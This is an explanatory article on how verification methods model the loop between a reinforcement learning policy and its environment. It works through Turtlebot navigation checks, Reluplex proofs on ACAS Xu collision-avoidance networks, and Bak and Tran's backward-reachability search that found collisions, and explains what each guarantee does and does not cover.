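# How verification methods model the loop between a reinforcement learning policy and its environment, and what their guarantees mean

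## The loop between policy and environment, and the parts of a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The decisions earn numerical rewards, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the program's current input into an action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, which nobody can check by reading it, and a policy with a high success rate in training can still have rare and serious failures. Verification tries to prove that the policy never does a particular harmful thing, or does it with no more than a stated probability.

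Each action a policy takes changes its environment, which then supplies the policy's next input. A proof about the policy's behaviour over time therefore needs a model of the environment as well, and that model is simpler than the real environment. Two proofs that a policy is "safe" can mean very different things because they make different simplifications.

### A robot and an obstacle

The Turtlebot 3 is a small, cheap robot that many research groups use. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained policies to drive it past obstacles to a target without a map. At every step the policy receives nine numbers. Seven are lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest object along a laser beam. The beams point 30 degrees apart across the robot's front half and reach one metre. The other two give the direction and distance of the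 target. The policy then picks one of three actions: move forward, or rotate 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position and heading and the locations of the obstacles and target. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, here the nine numbers. Two different rooms can produce the same nine numbers. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. A turn changes only the robot's heading, while a step forward moves the robot and may end in a collision. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions in a run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

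The usual formal model of the loop between policy and environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once a policy is fixed, the MDP assigns a probability to every trajectory. Rewards and discounting matter for training, but a safety proof can usually ignore them and show only that no trajectory reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision.

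### Why a "safe" verdict carries over and an "unsafe" one may not

Nobody can check every trajectory, because even a single lidar reading has infinitely many possible values. The work also grows with each step. Landers and Doryab (2023) state in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that, in the worst case, verifying t consecutive decisions by a network of n nodes is as hard as verifying one decision by a network of t·n nodes, so the effort can grow from the order of 2ⁿ to the order of 2^(t·n). Proofs therefore use an abstraction, which is a simpler model of the policy, the environment or both.

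The most useful abstractions are over-approximations, which include every behaviour of the system they model and usually some that cannot occur. The simplest example is interval arithmetic. To add 2 to every number between l and u, it computes only l + 2 and u + 2, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. It can introduce impossible values when quantities depend on each other. For example, if a network subtracts a lidar reading between 0 and 1 from a copy of itself, the true answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and returns the whole range from −1 to 1. If any answer above 0.5 counts as unsafe, the abstraction contains unsafe answers that the network can never produce. A failure that occurs in the abstraction but not in the system is called a spurious counterexample.

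Let R be the set of states that the system can reach, R̂ the set that the abstraction can reach, and U the set of unsafe states. Over-approximation means that R lies inside R̂. If R̂ and U have no state in common, then neither do R and U, so a "safe" verdict for the abstraction also holds for the system. If R̂ and U overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the system itself may or may not be able to reach the unsafe states in R̂. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) gives the same argument for a network N with a single output that must not exceed a limit c. A simplified network N̄ over-approximates N if N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every permitted input x, so a proof that N̄ never exceeds c also proves that N never does. With c = 10, an input for which N̄ gives 12 appears to violate the limit. If N gives 9 for that input, the counterexample is spurious, and a finer abstraction is needed.

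A verification method is sound if every property it reports as true is true of the model it was given, and complete if it reports every true property. Over-approximation preserves soundness but sacrifices completeness, so some safe systems will go unproved. Soundness applies only to the model, and even the network as the verifier represents it is a model. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network's exact arithmetic and wrong about the same network on real hardware, where rounding and the order of operations alter the output.

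Even a closely fitted abstraction is an over-approximation only if it includes all of the original system's behaviours. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) describes a procedure that trains a network to imitate a system's dynamics at sample points. A solver then checks the fit over the whole continuous domain, and wherever the check fails, the procedure takes new samples and trains again. Once the check succeeds, the learned model is a sound over-approximation. Without the check, it is a surrogate, a fitted replacement that may lack some of the original's behaviours, so a "safe" verdict about it may not hold for the original system.

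### Feedback, and the links between steps

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they are step-wise (one evaluation of the policy) or multi-step (whole trajectories), and how strong their guarantees are. Its comparison table also has an "RL readiness" column, which records whether a method works on a trained policy without much reformulation. Only three of the entries in the table are multi-step. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) had already noted the same emphasis on single evaluations of a network, which suits image classification but is a poor fit for a series of decisions.

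The axes reveal little about what a method assumes of the environment. A proof that assumes exactly known dynamics and a proof that allows any gust of wind up to some strength can both be formal, multi-step and sound. Marzari and colleagues note in passing that most methods reason over abstractions of the policy-environment loop, and that they differ in how explicitly they model feedback, uncertainty and temporal dependence. This distinction is more helpful than the axes here, because one can ask of any guarantee which of these the abstraction kept.

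Feedback is the effect of actions on later inputs. Landers and Doryab illustrate it with cruise control. A closed-loop system adjusts to hills and wind to hold the car's speed, while an open-loop system keeps the accelerator in one position regardless of the road. Reinforcement learning policies work in closed loop, which has long complicated theoretical analysis. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that when future observations depend on earlier actions, the data violate a common assumption of statistical learning theory, that they are independent draws from one distribution.

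A proof leaves out feedback when it covers a single decision over a set of inputs but not how the action affects the next input. Such a single-decision check can still be informative. Amir and colleagues tested 780 Turtlebot policies that had each reached at least 96% success in training. For each policy, they asked whether any sensor reading exists in which an obstacle is close ahead and the robot has room to turn away, yet the policy picks "forward". They ran the check with obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right, and 752 policies failed at least one version. A policy fails if even one such reading exists, however rare, so the result doesn't show how often the robots would crash. The team also reproduced flawed behaviour on a physical robot, which indicates that the failures were not artefacts of the method.

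Temporal dependence is the link between what happens at one step and what happens at later ones. The Turtlebot, for example, may turn right and then left. If the second turn brings back the original reading, a policy without randomness will repeat the two turns forever and never reach the target. The robot never hits anything, so each decision passes the collision check, and the fault can be found only by looking at the sequence. Amir and colleagues found that 619 of the 780 policies could fall into this loop. Only two policies passed all six checks, three for collisions and three for endless turning.

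The verification query has to link consecutive readings, since an obstacle present at one step cannot vanish at the next. The angle between neighboring beams equals the angle of one turn, so if the seven readings are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next seven are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. Without this constraint, the verifier could combine a first reading from one room with a second reading from another and report loops that no real room allows.

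Those extra loops would be a nuisance, but a "safe" verdict would still hold. In a worst-case proof, cutting the links between steps only adds impossible sequences to the possible ones, so the result is still an over-approximation. In a probabilistic analysis, cutting those links can make the computed probabilities wrong.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose each step of a run is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the other steps. The probability that 1,000 steps are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, and by then it is more likely than not to have failed. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 steps are safe, the failure rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

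That calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, if each step is safe in 99.9% of runs, the share of thousand-step runs that are safe throughout can be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%. If all the failures fall in the same 0.1% of runs, such as those that begin with a broken sensor, then 99.9% of runs are safe from start to finish. If each step's failures fall in different runs, a thousand steps at 0.1% each cover all the runs, so every run fails at some step.

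Which case applies depends on the physical situation. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) gives an example for each of three assumptions. Falling debris fits independence because each moment brings a fresh risk, so the chance of at least one collision is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the risk at step i. For a boat in a minefield, new risk at each step comes only from the water it has just entered. A pillar in an uncertain but fixed position either stands in the robot's path or does not, so passing it slowly in many small steps adds no risk.

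The wrong assumption can produce a large error. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, simulated a robot whose true chance of collision along a path was about 1%. Adding up the risks at separate points along the path gave about 23%, and multiplying the chances of safety as if the points were independent gave about 20%. Both estimates were too high because neighbouring points share nearly the same risk, and both formulas count it again at each point. As the spacing gets finer, the estimate from multiplication approaches a 100% chance of collision, whatever the true chance is. A per-step probability therefore tells us very little about a whole run unless we also know how the steps depend on each other, so the 37% is not a forecast for any particular robot.

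### Four ways to treat uncertainty

The dynamics in a proof may be deterministic, so that each state and action lead to exactly one next state. They may be nondeterministic, with a set of possible next states but no probabilities, and the proof must then hold for the worst choice. They may have known probabilities, as in an MDP, or unknown probabilities that must be estimated from data.

A drone flying among obstacles in changing wind illustrates the differences. In light wind it can take a short route past the obstacles, but a guarantee that covers the worst wind would require a long detour every day. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) treat the wind as a draw from an unknown distribution and learn about it from sampled environments, much as if the drone flew on several different days. They train a policy on some of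 the samples and hold back the rest. For each held-back environment, they use recorded flights to bound the transition probabilities, which gives an interval MDP. From these bounds they compute a minimum performance that the policy should reach there.

Let p(θ) be the probability that the drone completes its task in wind conditions θ, and let g be the guaranteed level of performance. The risk r is the probability that a new day brings conditions with p(θ) < g. Their result guarantees that r ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − η. For example, suppose g is 90%, ε is 5% and η is 1%. Then, with 99% confidence, the drone has at least a 90% chance of success on at least 95% of days. A user may discard the worst few sampled environments as outliers, which raises both g and ε. The guarantee applies only to days from the same distribution as the samples, so it would no longer hold if the drone moved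 to a windier region.

### One sentence for every guarantee

These different guarantees all fit one template: from these starting states, in every environment of this class, for this many steps, this property holds, with this probability and this confidence. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use a similar frame for robot policies, where the aim is to prove that for all initial states in some set, a given controller in some environment produces trajectories that satisfy a specification. The template adds the horizon (the number of steps or length of time covered), the probability and the confidence. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish proof from falsification, the search for one trajectory that breaks the specification. Finding such a trajectory shows that the specification can be violated, but a search that finds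 none is a proof only if it was exhaustive.

The Turtlebot checks and the drone fill the template like this:

| Part of the guarantee | Turtlebot, one decision | Turtlebot, alternating turns | Drone in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Every reading with an obstacle close ahead and room to turn | Every reading short of the target with some direction free | The drone's starting positions |
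| Environments | None modelled | Obstacles that stay put between turns | Winds from the same distribution as the samples |
| Steps | One | Two, which would then repeat for ever | The whole flight, however long |
| Property | The policy does not pick "forward" | The policy does not get stuck turning right and left | The chance of reaching the target without a collision is at least g |
| Probability | Not used: the claim covers every case | Not used: the claim covers every case | True in at least 1 − ε of environments |
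| Confidence | Not needed: no sampled data | Not needed: no sampled data | At least 1 − η |

The drone's column separates probability from confidence, which are easy to confuse. The probability concerns future days and their weather, while the confidence accounts for the chance that the sampled days were unusually calm. More sampling can tighten the bound on the risk or raise the confidence in that bound, but it doesn't change the risk itself.

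## Aircraft collision avoidance checked one decision at a time

Researchers in this field have most often verified networks from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) to turn or to carry on when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its advice comes from a very large table that its designers computed from a Markov decision process.

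Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the method using simplified systems of their own. They divide encounters into a grid of states and give each advisory in each state a value Q(s, a), which starts at zero. They then repeat the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

until the values settle. The sum runs over next states s′, the maximum over next advisories a′, R is the reward and γ the discount factor. The rewards penalise near collisions and also needless alerts. This is planning with a known model, not learning by trial and error, but the product is the same as in much of reinforcement learning: a score for every action in every state.

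The ACAS Xu table needs over 2 GB of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate it, which together need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five are the network's inputs. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second.

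Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Simulation cannot test every input, and a network can still give a wrong output on one that was missed, so Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties over whole regions of inputs.

### A property as two sets

One of their ten properties, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every combination of inputs in these ranges:

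| Input | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | The intruder is close |
| Bearing θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | It is within 3.5 degrees of straight ahead |
| Relative heading ψ | At least 3.10 radians, where π is the maximum | It is flying almost directly at the ownship |
| Ownship speed | At least 980 feet per second | |
| Intruder speed | At least 960 feet per second | |

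For all of these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. The network must therefore command a turn, but any turn satisfies the property. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The three exceptions are for encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, presumably because a turn may be unnecessary then.

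X is the input region, f is the network, and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. Here Y contains every set of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is lowest. The network violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X.

### Searching for a violating input

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active (z is positive and passes through unchanged) or inactive (the output is 0). Once a verifier fixes which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to check one by one.

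The search works as follows on a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The input ranges from −1 to 1, and an output of 1.5 or more is unsafe. If only h₁ is active, y equals x, and if only h₂ is active, y equals −x, so y is at most 1 in both cases. If neither is active, y is 0. They cannot both be active, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. The network is therefore safe for every input in this range.

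Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Reluplex starts with values that break some constraints and repairs the violations one by one, which avoids most of the case-splitting. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs to that unit. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the rest. The search ends with either an input that violates the property being checked or a proof that none exists.

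Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing, with 52,080 splits. It also solved all eight simpler queries within a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. However, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst case remains very slow, and Reluplex timed out on some other properties.

A violation can also mean that the property is wrong. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The team judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A violation of φ₈ was a real fault because the network did not match the table it was supposed to imitate, and the team planned to retrain it.

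### Bounding the outputs

The other main approach bounds the output over the entire region at once. In the tiny network, x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and cannot both be large. The result is inconclusive because the unsafe outputs start at 1.5.

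The verifier can then split the region. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ swap roles and the bound is the same. Both halves are safe, so the whole region is safe. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, keeps splitting only the pieces it cannot settle. It may split the input region, as here, or split individual units into active and inactive cases.

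Better bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

### Which comparison proves safety

The network is safe on X if the bounded set of outputs does not overlap Y. An overlap is inconclusive because the bounded set is an over-approximation.

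The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives a different test in its Definition 2, where a violation exists if and only if the reachable outputs lie entirely inside the unsafe set. Containment does prove a violation, since every input in X would then be unsafe, but a violation can also exist without containment. Suppose the tiny network's unsafe outputs start at 0.9 instead of 1.5. The input 0.95 now gives an unsafe output, but the output range from 0 to 1 is not contained in the unsafe set, so there is no violation under a literal reading of Definition 2. The survey's Definition 1 correctly defines the problem as whether any violating input exists.

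The survey's Example 1, where a robot with an obstacle ahead must not drive forward, has a similar slip. The survey uses Y for unsafe outputs but writes it as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, where y₀ is the score for "forward" and y₁ and y₂ are the scores for turns. That condition describes the safe case, where a turn scores higher than "forward". The unsafe condition is y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂). A verifier given the printed condition would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away.

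### Mapping all the bad inputs

A single violating input doesn't show how common violations are, so some methods compute the set of all inputs in X that lead to an unsafe output, called the preimage of Y. If unsafe outputs start at 0.9 in the tiny network, the preimage is the inputs from −1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1, which make up 10% of the region.

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, and an exact method can use this. These zones are polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, and the unsafe inputs within each one form a smaller polyhedron. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) starts from one zone and crosses its sides into neighbouring zones until it has covered the region. The algorithm can stop at the first zone that contains unsafe inputs, and on an ACAS Xu problem it found them faster than a leading method that works through the network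 layer by layer. Mapping every zone takes much more computation, since a network with a few hundred units can have 100,000 to a million zones.

Approximate maps are far cheaper. Marzari and colleagues compare four methods on VCAS, a vertical collision avoidance task:

| Method | Share of the bad region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
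| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

The two methods that finish in under a second are probabilistic. Engineers can use a map of the bad inputs to choose new training data or to decide where a backup controller should take over. The map doesn't prove that the rest of the region is safe, because it omits over 9% of the bad inputs.

### The tools in 2025

Developers compare their tools at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries, which test the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. In 2017,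 Reluplex took about four and a half days on φ₁ alone and left four of the 45 networks undecided.

The count of 47 violations overstates the number of dangerous faults. Katz and colleagues had already found 36 of the violations, including the 35 of φ₂ that they considered acceptable. The competition also checks properties on networks that the original study deliberately left out.

α,β-CROWN won the competition overall. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. Some tools still gave wrong answers, and rounding caused a further problem: some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Reluplex had a related weakness, since it used floating-point arithmetic for speed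 and its developers said that this did not guarantee soundness.

### What a passed check leaves open

A proof of φ₃ covers every input in the region, including those never tested in simulation, but not what happens before or after the decision. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this kind "sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time.

In φ₃, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they are already at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will follow even if the network gives the advice φ₃ requires. Only an earlier advisory could have prevented it, and φ₃ places no condition on earlier advisories.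 It also doesn't cover whether a policy that turns in time would ever encounter such inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that networks from the same family are unsafe once the analysis includes the aircraft's motion.

Still, leaving out the environment has advantages. A proof that uses no model of wind, pilots or intruders cannot be invalidated by errors in such a model. Apart from rounding errors, any violation the check finds is real, and engineers can reproduce it by running the network once. The checks also scale better than analyses of whole trajectories. Marzari and colleagues describe the tools for single decisions as the most mature, while methods that cover many steps do not yet have standard benchmarks. These are good reasons to run such checks first and to treat a failure as more informative than a pass.

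### Deriving the property from the dynamics

The φ properties came from intuition about what a sensible system would do. If a property is instead derived from the dynamics, checking single decisions can prove that the closed loop is safe.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checks VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend, one decision at a time. An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still escape a near mid-air collision by then switching to a strong climb or descent. This must hold for the worst case among the ways a pilot might comply.

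If the network picks a safeable advisory now, at least one will still be available a second later. The same holds at every later second, so if the network always picks a safeable advisory when one exists, an encounter that begins with one available never ends in a near mid-air collision. The verifier therefore only has to check, for each advisory, whether the network ever picks it in a state where it is not safeable but another advisory is.

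Accelerating aircraft follow parabolas, but Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. The team therefore replaced the curves with straight segments, preferring to mark too much as unsafe rather than too little, and cut the regions into slices. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run. The networks failed 3,957 of the queries (about 9.4%).

About two thirds of the failures were "clear of conflict" advisories, and some were serious because a collision was imminent. Others came from the strictness of the property. In some places, the states where the aircraft must climb and those where it must descend meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch advisories exactly there, and a trained approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues proposed a looser property that applies only where at least two advisories are safeable, but they had not yet worked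 out what it would guarantee.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the idea into a general method. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. A proof in a logic for physical systems shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. The proof also supplies an invariant, a set of states that such a controller never leaves. They then need to verify only single decisions, by checking that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant.

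The running example is a car following another that travels at constant speed. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what the envelope does. Let the gap be p metres and the closing speed v metres per second. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision each second. The invariant is p > v²/10, the condition under which full braking avoids a crash. At a closing speed of 10, the car needs a gap of more than 10 metres. If the gap is 25 metres, it may coast for a second, because 15 metres will remain. Coasting at 16 metres would leave only 6 and make a crash unavoidable, so a network that does this fails the check even though no crash has happened yet.

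Most verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot handle the v² in this condition. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool that breaks such conditions into linear queries and handles the remainder exactly. They used it to prove that vertical collision avoidance networks are safe without a time limit in some scenarios, and to map the failures in others.

These proofs still depend on a model of the environment, but the model is now part of the property being verified. In the car example, the proof assumes that the car in front holds its speed, so the guarantee does not apply if that car brakes.

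## The same collision-avoidance networks in simulated flight

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran included that motion in their 2022 study of the original 45 ACAS Xu networks, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues had already studied these networks in closed loop in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. But according to Bak and Tran, earlier analyses covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran set out to cover every starting state and speed in the system's operating range. Newer methods avoid some of their study's limits.

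Bak and Tran simplified the encounter in the system's favour:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and it turns only when an advisory tells it to.
- The sensors measure everything exactly.
- The ownship obeys each advisory at once and exactly. "Clear of conflict" means that it flies straight on.
- The networks issue an advisory once a second, and the analysis looks for collisions only at those moments.

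Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The aircraft either stay at the same altitude throughout or lose their vertical separation at a steady rate. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation left.

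### Rounding the state

A closed-loop proof has to account for the network's decision at every second of the encounter, and reasoning about hundreds of ReLUs each time would be very slow. Bak and Tran avoided this by adding state quantisation to the controller. Before each decision, the controller rounds the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds to a point on a grid, and the network receives only the rounded values. In the coarsest grid, a cell is 500 feet wide in each direction and spans 100 feet per second of speed and 1.5 degrees of heading.

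All states in a cell lead to the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for every state in that cell. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or type. But the number of cells multiplies with each extra input, so the method suits only controllers with few inputs. Jia and Rinard had used rounding in 2021 to verify single decisions.

The rounding affects only the network's inputs, and the modelled aircraft still move from their exact positions. Bak and Tran describe that motion with horizontal coordinates and velocities instead of the distances and angles that the networks take as inputs. One second of a given turn is then a linear operation, which a computer can apply exactly to a whole flat-sided set of states, forwards or backwards in time.

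### Working backwards from a collision

Forward reachability computes where all the possible starting states can lead. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could have led to them.

Suppose a cart starts between 20 and 30 metres from a wall. Each second, its controller stops it for good if the wall is 8 metres away or less, and otherwise lets it roll 10 metres. If distances are first rounded to the middle of cells 10 metres wide, the controller treats every distance from 0 to 10 metres as 5. The cart can hit the wall only by rolling from within that cell, where the controller always stops it, so the rounded system is safe.

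The original controller is not safe. From 29 metres, the cart rolls to 19 and then to 9. Because 9 is more than 8, the controller lets the cart roll again, and it hits the wall. A finer grid with cells 2 metres wide reveals the problem. On this grid, the controller treats distances from 8 to 10 metres as 9 and lets the cart roll. The backward search can now continue to the cell from 18 to 20 metres and then to the cell from 28 to 30, where the cart is allowed to start. Running the original controller from 29 metres confirms the crash.

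Bak and Tran's search follows the same pattern. They place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 partitions by the ownship's position (4 cells), speed (11) and heading (240), the intruder's speed (12), the last advisory (5) and the type of vertical motion (2).

The last advisory determines how the ownship was turning, so the program can run the final second backwards exactly. It then runs the network on each cell that the earlier states occupy and keeps the cells where the network gives that advisory. Which network runs depends on the advisory before that one, so the program tries all five. It repeats these steps until no states remain or it reaches a permitted starting state.

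If the search reaches a permitted starting state, the program replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay is safe, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this refinement eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision under the original networks.

In collision avoidance, working backwards can prevent a false alarm that many forward methods produce when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side. Those forward methods enclose all the robot's possible positions in one convex shape, which also covers the obstacle between the two routes. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) used a backward method to certify a model of a ground robot in an avoidance task where forward analysis failed.

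The backward search can also be much faster. Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis of a simpler horizontal system took 227 hours of processor time and covered 74 million cells. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute, using 38,400 partitions. But the comparison is uneven, because the forward method analysed networks without rounding and could allow for inexact turns and sensor errors.

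### The collisions it found

The search over the full range of speeds usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks collided as well when Bak and Tran replayed these encounters. They published four collisions in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but they collided about a minute later |
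| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear, and the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were losing vertical separation, and the ownship kept turning right until they collided |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory changed from weak left to strong right 16 seconds before the end |

The encounter at 114 feet per second is the most worrying because the system itself causes the collision. The intruder is approaching from behind, and the ownship has already left the intruder's path. The published starting state implies that the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the ownship had flown straight on. Instead, the networks command right turns for nearly a minute, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

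Bak and Tran think a jump in the network's bearing input probably caused the collision with the slow intruder. Bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, and both extremes mean "directly behind". When the intruder crosses that line, the input changes by almost 360 degrees although the aircraft have barely moved. The advisory switches from left to right in that same second.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety only for a fast ownship. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used a finer grid, covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The attempt failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000, and further refinement produced the collision at 964.1 feet per second.

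### Proof compared with random simulation

Bak and Tran also tested whether random simulation would have found these failures. They ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, as in the earlier certification work, keeping their ideal assumptions and drawing the starting states evenly from the whole operating range. In 100 batches both aircraft were at the same altitude, and in another 100 their vertical separation was shrinking.

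The level batches averaged 17 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The other 100 batches averaged 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters overall. At least 93 of them therefore had no collisions, so an engineer who ran only one would probably have seen no sign of a problem.

In the level collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. One sentence in the paper reverses this, describing a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but the averages agree with the rest of the results. Simulation also missed the extreme cases. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the simulated level collisions, but the backward search found one with the ownship flying at 882. When vertical separation was shrinking, the ownship's top speed was 343 in the simulated collisions, and the backward search found a collision at 964.

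But simulation can estimate how often failures happen, which the backward search does not. The rates above apply only to evenly drawn starting states, and real traffic is distributed differently. In the earlier simulations, which used realistic encounters with errors in sensing and control, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. That figure doesn't separate collisions caused by the errors from those caused by the advisories.

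Safety studies of these systems often compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevented 100 collisions and caused one would score very well. Bak and Tran give the intruder approaching from behind as an example of a case that this comparison can miss.

### Which system each result applies to

The proof and the collisions concern different controllers, and neither of them is the equipment on sale:

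| System | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks with rounding | Proved safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, under the ideal assumptions |
| Original networks without rounding | Shown to be unsafe, with collisions at ownship speeds up to 964.1 feet per second |
| ACAS Xu equipment | Not tested |

The proof for the rounded system doesn't carry over to the original networks. At ownship speeds above 1,000 feet per second, the study neither proves the original networks safe nor shows a collision. Rounding replaces some of the original advisories with different ones, so the rounded system can lack behaviours that the original has and is not an over-approximation. In the cart example, the system with coarse rounding was safe even though the original was not. Teuber and colleagues make this objection when they describe quantisation as analysing only a surrogate system.

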